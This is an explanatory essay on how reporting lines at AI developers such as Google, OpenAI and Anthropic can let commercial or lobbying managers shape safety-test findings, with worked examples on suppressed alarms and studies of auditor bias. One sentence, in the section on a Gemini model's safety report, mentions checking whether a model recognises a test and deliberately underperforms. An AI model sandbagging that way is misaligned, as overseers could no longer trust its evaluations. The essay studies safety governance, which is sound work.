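# Conflicts of interest when safety assurance reports to commercial or policy leaders

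## What safety assurance is and what a reporting line controls

In late August 2026, Google was about to move roughly 90 people who assess AI's risks and social effects from Google DeepMind to its global affairs division, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). DeepMind develops Google's most advanced models, while global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that some of these staff feared for their independence and their access to the developers' work, and that Google said the change would put them in a stronger position to make its models safe. The move raises the question of what happens to safety findings when the people who test a hazardous product answer to managers who must sell it or win governments over to it.

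Safety assurance is the work of testing a product and judging, for those who decide on its release, whether its risks are acceptable. The release decision is the formal choice to deploy, delay, restrict or withhold the product. Someone more senior than the testers usually makes it. An override occurs when a senior person goes ahead against a safety finding or recommendation. A reporting line is the chain of managers who control a person's tasks, budget, pay and career, and who receive that person's findings. At an AI developer, the line may run through research, a commercial department or the policy function, often called global affairs, which handles lobbying, government relations and public policy. Commercial and policy staff may share responsibility for market access, which means persuading governments, regulators or large buyers to approve, buy or pay for a product.

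Older industries have also had to rely on employees to report findings that their employer may not want. A bank has a chief risk officer (CRO), who oversees its risk-taking and reports on it to senior management and the board. Under delegated certification in aviation, a regulator lets a manufacturer's own employees approve designs or products on the regulator's behalf. Drug companies practise pharmacovigilance, which means collecting and assessing evidence that a medicine causes harm, especially after it goes on sale.

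### From test to publication

Suppose a tester at an AI developer wants to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European rules on advanced AI, provides a threshold to test against. A model enters the second of three tiers of chemical and biological risk when it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help towards creating a known threat.

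Somebody had to draw that line, though, and choose to test this risk ahead of others. OpenAI estimates the likelihood and severity of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before it deploys a model. It is still working out an approach to harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model in influence operations, and argues that monitoring after release often suits that risk better than testing beforehand. This may well be right, but it is also a choice about what to leave unmeasured. A manager who would rather not know something can most easily avoid finding out at this stage, because without a test there is no result to suppress.

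Next, someone must decide which version of the model the tester gets, whether its refusals are switched on, and how much time, computing power and tooling to provide. These decisions partly determine the result. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's capabilities as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools and techniques may draw out more. A superior can therefore reduce the measured danger by restricting the tester's access, tools, computing power or time, even without meaning to. Providing the model late and with a small computing budget will reduce it, even if the superior never tells anyone what result to reach.

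Automated tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. Low scores can help rule out a capability, but high scores do not prove it, so OpenAI adds evidence from expert testers and outside evaluations and reaches what it calls "a holistic judgment". Some judgment seems unavoidable, but it lets a superior influence the result by asking for another study only when the answer is unwelcome. OpenAI says it has used this discretion cautiously, treating some models as over a threshold because it could not show that they were under it. A less cautious manager could use the same discretion to treat such models as under the threshold.

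The written assessment comes next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its own safety rules in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under this policy, in-house experts draft a Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. A superior can change the report's wording at this stage. "We could not rule out that the model helps a novice" and "we found no evidence that the model helps a novice" may describe the same experiment, but only the first would make an executive hesitate.

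At Anthropic, the report and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide both whether the assessment is adequate and whether deployment goes ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, receive the decision afterwards, along with the report and the criticism. Deployment needs their approval only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create most of the risk.

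OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a different route, in which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from several departments, makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group bases its advice on written reports about the model's capabilities and safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. These arrangements may change because the company was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

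Both companies give senior people the power to override, which is not improper, because someone has to decide. The problem arises when the person who decides has also helped shape the finding. Rejecting a clear warning leaves a record that a board can ask about, but an executive who had the warning softened beforehand has nothing to override, so no such record exists.

The last stage is publication. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, regardless of when it releases models, and adds a separate analysis when it deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public. It may cut material for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets or privacy, or to keep dangerous information from the public. It discloses that each cut exists and gives the full text to at least 200 employees, who can compare the two versions. Anthropic must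 get an outside review when the report covers a model past the company's threshold for automating AI research and the cuts would stop a reader from judging the conclusions. Since April 2026 the trust can also request such a review, according to Anthropic's log of changes. Much still depends on how people inside the company interpret words such as "significantly".

### What the superior controls

A reporting line controls, in whole or in part:

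- the tester's appointment, pay, promotion and dismissal
- the budget, including computing power
- access to the model and to the people who built it
- the wording of reports
- who hears a concern.

The power to appoint has an effect before testers have found anything, because whoever hires the head of testing chooses between a stubborn candidate and an agreeable one. Control over access to the board is the easiest to overlook. If a tester can reach the board only through her manager, she has to take any complaint about that manager to the same person.

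Companies can give staff a way to raise concerns outside their reporting line. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy, anonymously if they like, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient is a board member. The company also promises to protect staff who use the channel from retaliation. But the channel covers only breaches of the policy. A tester who thinks her superiors followed every rule and still reached the wrong judgement has to rely on the internal criticism that accompanies the Risk Report, which does at least go to the board.

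### Conflict of interest

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. A US Institute of Medicine committee drew on his work in 2009, but its definition, set out in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, refers to circumstances that create "a risk" of undue influence. This small change is useful because it lets us identify a conflict without claiming that undue influence has occurred or usually does.

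For a safety tester, the primary interest is a correct judgement of the danger. Secondary interests include a bonus, shares in the employer, a promotion, or the boss's good opinion. Most of these are legitimate within limits, and the committee counted professional advancement among them. It explained that rules tend to focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more. This matters here because a reporting line affects a tester's career as much as her finances.

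Saying that someone has a conflict of interest is a judgment about their situation, not their character, because the conflict exists whether or not they give way to it. People in such situations often answer that they would never let it affect them and that others should look at their record. The National Academies committee gave two replies. First, outsiders can seldom establish a person's motives, and trying to do so would be intrusive. Second, most of the people affected by a decision cannot judge whether it was sound, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls with plausible reasons on either side, as the biological test above was.

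An executive who weighs a model's value to medical research against its danger faces a different kind of hard choice, which the committee called a conflict of obligation, between two duties that each have a fair claim to come first. Executives may also properly consider revenue when they decide on a release, but they should not let it influence the finding on how dangerous the model is. That finding is separate from the decision about whether the danger is worth accepting, and a reporting line can let one person decide both.

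On this definition, every salaried tester has a conflict of interest. The term still distinguishes between cases, because the committee treated "undue" as a matter of degree and context, and some conflicts are much easier to remove than others. Anthropic has a strict rule for its outside reviewers. Neither they nor anyone above them in their own organisation's reporting chain may have a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone there. No employee could meet that standard when reviewing their own employer, but a company can still choose whom its employees report to.

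### The sales chief and the lobbying chief

Commercial and policy leaders have different interests. A sales chief focuses on revenue and deadlines, so a safety finding is unwelcome if it delays a launch or forces the company to remove a feature customers want. The same person may welcome rigorous testing when a large buyer asks for evidence of safety.

A lobbying chief gains little from launching a model one week earlier and might gladly accept a delay that avoids a scandal before a vote. A written finding that such models can help a novice make a weapon, and that present safeguards do not prevent this, is more damaging to the lobbying chief because any legislator who reads it can use it to argue for regulation. Reporting to a lobbying chief therefore most threatens the choice of research topics and the wording and publication of findings. One would expect a sales chief to tolerate an alarming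 report that stays private as long as the model ships, so reporting to sales most threatens the release decision.

A frightening result may also serve the lobbying chief's interest if the company is campaigning for strict rules that its rivals would find hard to meet. Policy staff also have legitimate reasons to work on safety documents. OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to satisfy legal requirements. Anthropic's Risk Report must cover the policy function's own work in some cases. It must describe what the company has done to encourage regulation when Anthropic justifies going ahead by comparison with other developers' risks and judges the risk from the whole industry to be high.

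### Four kinds of independence

Independence is the freedom to choose what to test, reach a finding and report it without being penalized by the people the finding would inconvenience. Different findings inconvenience different people, so calling a team independent means little without saying whom it is independent of.

A safety assurance team may be independent of the researchers and engineers who built the model and want to see it used, of commercial leaders, of the policy function, or of the company as a whole. No employee can be fully independent of the company, and being an outsider does not guarantee independence either. Anthropic says that its outside reviewers should not be teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on continued work with it and similar companies.

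A team can gain one of these and lose another at the same time. Google's transfer separated its testers from the builders but placed the testers under the policy function. Moving a team from the sales department into the research laboratory would free it from the revenue target, but it would then work alongside the people whose work it has to judge. A consultancy hired by the lobbying department is formally outside the company, yet it depends on that department for its next contract. No single department commands a committee like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, but its members presumably still have departments to go back to.

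### Dual reporting and the three lines

The usual remedy is dual reporting, in which a person answers to an executive for daily management and to the board for findings, appointment, pay and removal. It often appears with the three lines model, which divides duties among those who own a risk, those who oversee it and the internal auditors who check both.

In a hypothetical small company that makes electric blankets, the first line is the production manager, who runs the factory and owns the risk that a blanket catches fire. The second line is a safety engineer, who sets the temperature limits, tests samples and argues with the production manager. The third is an internal auditor, who does neither job and checks whether the other two did what the company's rules require. One November, the engineer finds that a few blankets in every thousand overheat. If she reports only to the head of sales,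 her bonus is set by someone who could lose December sales because of her finding. Under dual reporting, she would still agree her timetable with an executive, but she would take the finding to the board, which would also decide her pay and whether she keeps her job. Sending the board a copy of her report while the head of sales still sets her bonus would be a much weaker arrangement.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, gave the auditor the strongest protection in its earlier position paper on the model. The board hires and fires the chief auditor, approves the audit plan and its resources, and meets the auditor without management present. Leaders of the second line, such as a chief risk officer, may also have a direct line to the board, and the law requires this in some regulated financial institutions. But the IIA held that second-line roles "are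 never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because their advice forms part of management's own decisions. An AI tester whose finding informs the release decision fits that description, so a better reporting line would protect her but would not make her as independent as an auditor.

The IIA replaced that paper on July 8, 2026. The new version says second-line roles provide expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, the risk-management writer Norman Marks objects that this definition is wide enough to include the finance department, among others. He would have preferred a second line of people who provide assurance and report to management. His complaint has some force at an AI developer, where a single team may design a model's safeguards and also judge whether they work, which puts it in two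 lines. The IIA had a rule that auditors decline to give assurance on activities they run or have recently run. Developers could apply the same rule to testers, so that whoever built the filter against questions about biological weapons does not also sign the statement that it works.

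## Where AI developers place safety assurance

Google has rearranged the staff who assess its AI at least three times since January 2024. It sent most of one review team to a central Trust and Safety department, then brought other teams into the laboratory that builds its models. In September 2026 it moved about 90 people from that laboratory to its lobbying division. OpenAI and Anthropic say more than Google about how a finding reaches the people who decide on a release.

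### Google's teams from 2018 to 2024

Jen Gennai founded Google's Responsible Innovation team in 2018. Its job was to review internal AI projects for compliance with the company's AI principles, according to HyScaler's *Discover Google AI Ethics Team Crumbles As Leader Departs And Faces Restructuring*. In the three lines model, this was second-line work because the reviewers checked projects that other people owned.

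Google broke up the team in January 2024. *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog* (Chen, 2024) reported that about 10% of the team's members stayed and 90% moved to Trust and Safety. Gennai and Sara Tangdall, another influential member, left the same month. From much the same facts, Chen presented the restructuring as a sign of Google's dedication to ethical AI, while HyScaler thought the team was crumbling. Choosing between these readings requires knowing whether the reviewers who moved could still delay a project, which the headcount cannot show.

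A second move followed in April. In *Building for our AI future*, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet, told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would join Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He confirmed that other responsibility teams had recently moved to Trust and Safety, where Google was spending more on testing. He argued that the changes would make it clearer who was accountable for what and tighten the feedback between models, products and users.

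This is a good argument for access, because a tester who works beside the developers learns early what they are building and can ask for changes while changes are still easy to make. But in the same memo, Pichai also moved Google's model-building teams into DeepMind to speed up their work, so the testers joined a laboratory whose managers had just been told to hurry. He did not discuss whether the testers would be independent of those managers.

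### Who approves a Gemini model

According to Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026), a Launch Review forum inside DeepMind approves new versions of Gemini, the company's main family of models. Products that use the models go through separate reviews, some of which are conducted centrally.

Google also has an AGI Futures Council, whose members are senior managers and Alphabet directors. It advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Directors on the council presumably hear a good deal about safety, but its brief does not make it the place to raise disputes about whether an upcoming model is ready for release.

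The April 17 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes five steps for judging the most serious risks. The company identifies a risk, measures how dangerous the model would be without safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining danger, and decides whether to accept it. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A model reaches a Critical Capability Level when, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It reaches a Tracked Capability Level when the harm would be significant but not severe.

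A researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI pointed out in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* that Google's tracked and critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe". Google does not explain where one ends and the other begins. At the tracked level it makes a lighter assessment, while at the critical level it must add a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the risk is now acceptable. A manager who wanted a quicker release could therefore argue for "significant" without disputing any measurement.

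Developers have similar discretion when they update a model. Google repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningfully greater capabilities and Google also believes that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. The first condition depends partly on benchmark scores. For the second, people at Google must judge, before doing the full assessment, whether its result might make them reconsider accepting the risk. Google may run lighter tests to help them decide.

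At the last step, Google may consider what other companies' public models can already do, reasoning that a model adds little danger if equally capable ones are available with few safeguards. It may also accept weaker protection for a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. This second rule makes benefits part of the test for acceptable risk, so Google assesses the danger and decides whether to accept it in a single judgement.

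Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it says that safeguards should balance safety with innovation. Any developer would have to make similar judgements, but the more a framework relies on judgement, the more it matters who makes it. Google covers this in one paragraph, saying that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization" and that there are legal, compliance and safety reviews with procedures for escalation. The GovAI researcher, who liked much else in the update, objected that Google did not say "who can block a deployment, or what happens when internal teams disagree". The February report partly answers the first point, since a forum that approves releases can presumably refuse them, but it does not address how disagreements are handled.

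The same researcher noticed that the framework now refers to "Google" where earlier versions used "Google DeepMind". By the end of the summer, the change looked more likely to be substantive.

### The transfer to global affairs

In August 2026 DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stopped running the laboratory and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Koray Kavukcuoglu would take over and report to Pichai, who wanted the laboratory to "continue to move fast". Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include developing Gemini models, frontier research and the Gemini app, which had more than 950 million monthly users.

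Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind's London staff wondered whether Google was shifting power to its Californian headquarters, and attributed the upheaval to stalled models, missed deadlines and burnout. Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026) reported that Google co-founder Sergey Brin had meanwhile been working to motivate employees.

So DeepMind was hardly a neutral place for testers just before the transfer. Those who stayed would answer, some levels up, to the executive in charge of both building Gemini and getting people to use it. Stanford's *Tom Lue*, an undated biography, describes Lue as DeepMind's vice president for frontier AI global affairs, in charge of its legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. One executive inside the laboratory already oversaw both policy and at least some safety work. It is unclear whether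 any of the 90 people worked for him, but the transfer may have changed their reporting line less than a move from a laboratory to a lobbying division suggests.

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal first reported the transfer after reviewing the internal email that announced it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Members told their managers they feared for their independence and access, and some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google refused.

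Blueprint for Free Speech reports that staff feared that if they saw less of the developers' work, they might no longer know which research questions to ask. This possibility is more worrying than a censored report, because testers know when a manager has cut a paragraph but do not know to test a new capability they never heard about. DIGITIMES reports that the concerns extended to cybersecurity threats in new models.

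These objections come from the people who know the work best, but their careers were also at stake. A job in a famous research laboratory helps most scientists' careers more than a job in a policy division, so a request to stay could reflect that as easily as a fear for public safety. The refusals do show that Google controlled the testers' appointments. It could have let the most alarmed testers move to research but chose not to, perhaps because losing its most committed members would have left the team much weaker.

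Google said the 2026 move was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together", whereas its reason in 2024 had been to bring testers closer to the models. Both aims are sensible, and a larger team may apply more consistent standards and have more influence in disagreements. But the 2026 explanation would equally have justified a move to Trust and Safety, where Google had sent most of the Responsible Innovation team, so it doesn't explain why Google chose the division that lobbies.

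Developers may have legitimate reasons to place safety testers with policy staff. When a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities. Staff who regularly deal with governments could do that quickly. Google's framework also argues that some safeguards protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them, and persuading other developers and their regulators is policy work. Testers who work alongside policy staff can correct their mistakes.

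She also works alongside the people whom an alarming finding would embarrass. The finding could change without anyone ordering it. Her managers might only ask whether the harm is really "severe", and the framework gives her little to cite in reply.

Google left its teams for model behaviour, privacy and security in DeepMind when it moved other safety staff out, and the transferred team kept its access to DeepMind's computing power. This account comes from Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned summary that deserves some caution. If it is right, the continued access matters because tests run with too little computing power would understate a model's danger. But the staff feared losing early versions of models and conversations with the people training them, which access to computing power does not provide.

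If the Launch Review forum still sits in DeepMind, as it did in February, the transfer also put weapons-risk testing and model approval under different executives. The testers answer to global affairs, while the forum that approves the model sits under Kavukcuoglu, and the two chains of command may not meet until they reach Pichai. This could help a tester who persists with an objection, because Kavukcuoglu does not set her pay and the head of her own division might take the objection to Pichai. It could equally exclude her from the approval discussion, where she would be represented by a policy manager who has his own reasons to avoid conflict.

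### Gemini 4 Argon

Google released Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, about a month after news of the transfer. Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that the model went first to cybersecurity defenders. Kovacs (2026) identified them in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* as a select group in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use around the world.

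Google described its approach to the safety and security of Gemini 4 Argon in an October 13 post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026), dated the same month, runs to more than 90 pages and covers independent outside testing for weapons risks, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. In the weapons chapter, Google also considers whether the model could recognise a test and deliberately underperform on it. In another chapter, Google concludes that AI now automates some parts of AI research but has not significantly accelerated it end to end.

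A staged launch and a long report are good signs that the testers are doing their job, but they are weak evidence that the transfer did no harm. Hassabis was already writing about progress on Gemini 4 in early August, when the testers still worked for DeepMind. They had probably designed many of the tests, and perhaps run some, before their managers changed. Argon is therefore better evidence of how testing worked under the old reporting line than under the new one.

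The restriction on access also concerned cybersecurity, and the security team was apparently among those that stayed. The people who moved specialised in weapons risks and psychological effects, so they may have had no part in any caution about hacking that shaped the launch.

Even if the transferred staff did have a say, the choice of launch would not show whether the testers or the policy staff prevailed, because both could favour the same one. A cautious tester would want to give defenders a head start over attackers. A lobbying chief might want the same, having little to gain from an early general launch and wanting a story about protecting hospitals. Policy influence would more likely show in the choice of tests, but a published report is unlikely to reveal which tests were never run.

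The outside testers are more informative because they do not report to global affairs. If their own accounts of Argon were more alarming than Google's summary of them, that would be a reason to suspect Google's wording. However, Google was already using outside testers before the transfer. It used assessors such as Apollo Research for Gemini 3 and gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to that model. Outside testers are also limited to the access that a developer gives them.

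Google's framework normally requires a full assessment before a new frontier model first goes to anyone outside the company. Google may skip it for a low-risk deployment, meaning a small, private release to particular groups, if "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. In a staged launch, a first release to vetted defenders could qualify. Whether or not Google used this exception for Argon, the framework leaves an important decision to a body it does not name.

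A disaster would not have settled the question either, since independent testers also miss things. Better evidence would come from internal company records showing which proposed tests managers dropped, how early staff received each version of a model, and how findings changed between the first and last drafts. The next major Gemini model should be more revealing than Argon, because the transferred team will have planned its tests under the new managers.

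### OpenAI and Anthropic

If a tester concludes that a model's safeguards against biological misuse do not work, and her manager thinks she is exaggerating, what happens next depends on the company.

At OpenAI, if the Safety Advisory Group agrees with her, the company's leaders must reject the group's recommendation to release the model, which gives the board committee a specific decision to ask about. That protection depends on her evidence reaching the group before her manager tones it down.

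Anthropic has no such group between the assessment and the decision, so its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer can side with the manager without overruling anyone's formal recommendation. The tester's criticism will still reach the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if it accompanies the Risk Report. Because it usually arrives after the decision, they can hold the two officials to account for a bad release but can seldom prevent one.

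The two procedures, which a company could combine, differ partly in timing. OpenAI's makes a disagreement visible before a release, while Anthropic's does more to preserve dissenting views that the decision-makers did not share.

A tester at Google can use the escalation procedures, though their details are unclear. If she is one of the 90, she would start with a manager in global affairs, while a forum in DeepMind would decide whether to approve the model. Google's framework does not show whether she could speak to that forum herself, or whether a director would learn that she had wanted to.

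None of the three companies requires the tester's consent for release, and there are good reasons not to, since one mistaken person could then stop a useful product. But the companies differ in how far a tester can escalate an objection against her manager's wishes.

| Company | Who tests or assesses | Whom they answer to, or who receives their findings | Who decides on release | Which board body hears of disputes |
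|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | The transferred team of about 90 tests for weapons risks and studies psychological effects; other safety teams stayed in DeepMind | Global affairs for the transferred team; DeepMind for the others | DeepMind's Launch Review forum, as of February 2026 | The safety framework names none; the AGI Futures Council, which includes Alphabet directors, advises on long-term questions |
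| OpenAI | Staff, with evidence from expert testers and outside evaluations | The Safety Advisory Group receives written reports | Company leadership, which can reject the group's advice | A board committee oversees the decisions |
| Anthropic | In-house experts, with criticism from colleagues and usually from outsiders | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the Risk Report and the criticism | The same two people, with board and trust approval in one special case | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the decision and the criticism afterwards |

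## How a manager's goals can change a safety finding

An escalation procedure helps a tester only once she has a finding and wants to press it. Before then, her manager's goals may have made her afraid for her career, determined who got her job, or steered her away from certain tests. They may also shape what she honestly believes and affect her report as it passes up the line. AI developers rarely publish draft findings or personnel decisions, so the best measurements of these effects come from studies of accountants, pollution auditors and students guessing the value of coins.

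### Pay and career

Suppose a tester is finishing the biological-weapons chapter for a model due out in May, and her manager will write her performance review in June. She knows that writing "we could not rule out" will delay the launch by several weeks, and that her manager has promised the launch date to his own boss. She might run one more analysis, hoping for a more reassuring result, or leave the point for a colleague to raise. This can happen without threats or punishment if staff believe the manager might punish them, so a company may have no dismissals or demotions on record even though everyone there is afraid.

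Fear does not always stop testers from reporting a costly finding. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August 2026 after cybersecurity researchers rated its model GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under the company's own framework. Some business customers lost access in the middle of a task. The account is thinly sourced, but if it is right, the company acted on a very expensive finding. The case is little evidence of how often that happens, since outsiders seldom hear about the findings that testers kept to themselves.

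### Who does the testing, and what they test

A manager who hires agreeable testers will tend to get findings that suit the manager, and resignations can have the same effect even if nobody plans it. Collins (2026), in 'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass', reported that a Google director had quit over the company's AI contracts with the US Department of Defense. Safety teams can lose people in the same way, though this dispute was not about a safety test. Suppose four of a team's ten testers would keep pressing a concern that their manager doubted. If three of those four resign and the company replaces them with people who would let the matter drop, only one persistent tester remains, without anyone having changed their mind.

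This is hard to prove from outside. People also leave for better pay, and a manager may have good reason to avoid a candidate who treats every odd result as an emergency.

Even a stubborn team works on what its manager assigns. Suppose a team covers both weapons risks and the psychological effects of chatbots, as Google's transferred team does, but can run only one large study this quarter. A legislature is considering a bill on chatbots for teenagers, and the team's policy chief opposes it. The chief could choose the weapons study and easily defend the choice, since weapons are a grave risk. The team could report every number honestly, but the legislators would have no study of teenagers to read.

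### Alarms lost on the way up

A finding also has to reach someone who can act on it. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who fought Google's AI deal with the Pentagon while working there, complains that senior people never evaluated a framework he had proposed. His account is one side of a dispute about ethics and involves no test result, but it illustrates how a message can have no effect even when nobody rejects it.

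In *Risk Management Failures*, Stulz (2022) describes failure to communicate as one of several ways risk management goes wrong. He also warns against inferring such a failure from a loss, because the company may have understood the risk and reasonably taken it.

Managers in a reporting line can together suppress a large share of alarms even if each holds back only a few, without feeling that they hid much. If three managers in succession each drop 15% of the alarms they receive, about 61% get through (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85).

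Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. The test flags 90 of the dangerous models and misses 10. It also flags 90 of the 900 safe models and clears the other 810. With honest reporting, the person at the top hears that 820 models are clear, and 10 of those, or about 1.2%, are dangerous.

Now suppose that managers suppress 40% of the 180 alarms without regard to which are real. That clears another 72 models, 36 of them dangerous and 36 safe.

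| Out of 1,000 models | Honest reporting | 40% of alarms suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, reported as alarming | 90 | 54 |
| Safe, reported as alarming | 90 | 54 |
| Dangerous, reported as clear | 10 | 46 |
| Safe, reported as clear | 810 | 846 |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 10 / 820 = 1.2% | 46 / 892 = 5.2% |

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer. A dangerous model is now cleared with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.46, and a safe one with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore (0.1 × 0.46) / (0.1 × 0.46 + 0.9 × 0.94), or about 5.2%.

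A reader cannot detect this change from any single report, because a false clearance reads exactly like a true one. The total number of alarms falls from 180 to 108, but a reader who does not know how many dangerous models to expect may take that as good news. Honest testers would also raise 108 alarms if only ten models in 1,000 were dangerous. In that case, just one of the 892 cleared models would be dangerous, whereas here 46 are. Following up the alarms could reveal the difference, because half would prove real here, compared with one in twelve if only ten models were dangerous. But that would take many more models than any developer releases. With ten models a year, the reader would expect about two alarms from honest managers and one from the others, and that difference is far too small to notice.

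The result also depends on which alarms the managers drop. If they could drop only false ones, the share of cleared models that are dangerous would fall slightly, to 1.1%, but if they dropped only real ones, it would rise to 9.2%. Managers who filter alarms probably think they are dropping false ones, and because half of all alarms are false, they will often be right, which makes the habit easy to keep. Retesting some of the cleared models is the dependable way to check.

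### Bias from an assigned role

A conflict of interest can also bias a tester's findings without her knowing it. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for a process that leaves professionals unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. An AI tester might spend her morning helping policy staff tell a legislature that the company's safeguards work, then spend the afternoon grading transcripts in which the model partly answers a question about a toxin. She may grade them leniently while sincerely believing the grades are accurate.

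*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports three experiments on switching between roles. In the first, 139 professional auditors from one large accounting firm read five hard cases. Half imagined that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had particular reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form mentioned bias. The values the two groups put on the disputed items did not differ by a statistically significant amount.

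The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. They all read the same description of a company for sale. The agents first advised their own side, then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, with a cash bonus for coming close to the figure set by a panel of experts. The experts' figure was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuation by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

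The type of incentive, whether a fixed fee, a share of the result or the hope of future business, made no significant difference. In the third experiment, every agent earned the same fixed fee, and there was still a gap between the two sides, $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Getting to know the client first did not significantly widen the gap. More than half of the agents bet that their figures were within $1.5 million of the experts' figures, but only a quarter were.

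These results suggest that putting a tester on a fixed salary would not be enough if she still had to argue her department's case. They don't show that pay is harmless. Each experiment had only 56 agents divided among six conditions, so a moderate effect of money could easily have gone unnoticed. Nobody in the experiments faced punishment for a false report, and the agents may have repeated their first figure partly to seem consistent. Moore and colleagues conceded that the desire to seem consistent may have played a part, but thought it would be stronger for working professionals. That seems plausible for a tester whose name is on a document sent to a legislature.

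### A policy chief's bias can run either way

After reading identical documents, the agents shifted their judgments in opposite directions depending on whom they served. This indirectly supports the suspicion that AI testers who report to a head of lobbying could understate or exaggerate a danger to suit the current campaign.

A policy chief who is fighting a licensing law has reason to surround an alarming finding with caveats. If the company campaigns a year later for rules that burden its rivals, the chief has reason to drop those caveats because the finding now supports the campaign. A company that sells access to its models might even warn officials about rival models that anyone can download while reassuring them about its own.

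A sales chief's bias is easier to correct for than a policy chief's. A director who knows that testers answer to sales can doubt their reassurances and take their warnings seriously, since nobody in sales gains much from a false alarm. If the testers answered to a policy chief, the director would also have to know what the company was currently lobbying for and whether the finding helped its case.

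Exaggerating risks can also be dangerous. In the example of 1,000 models, suppose managers report every alarm but also turn a tenth of the 820 clear results into alarms. The models still cleared are no more dangerous than before, but there are now 262 alarms, of which 91 are real, so the share of real ones drops from half to about 35%. Directors who investigate them will learn to take alarms less seriously, and may then dismiss a real one. A policy chief would also exaggerate only the risks that the favoured rule addresses, and testers who focus on those would have less time for the others.

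### When a trader ignores an independent risk manager

Even if a company freed its testers from all these pressures, the people who build and sell the product would still have their own incentives. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, in *Financial Risk Management* (2009), asked when such incentives defeat an independent check. In their model, a trader proposes one of two assets, and a risk manager approves or blocks the purchase.

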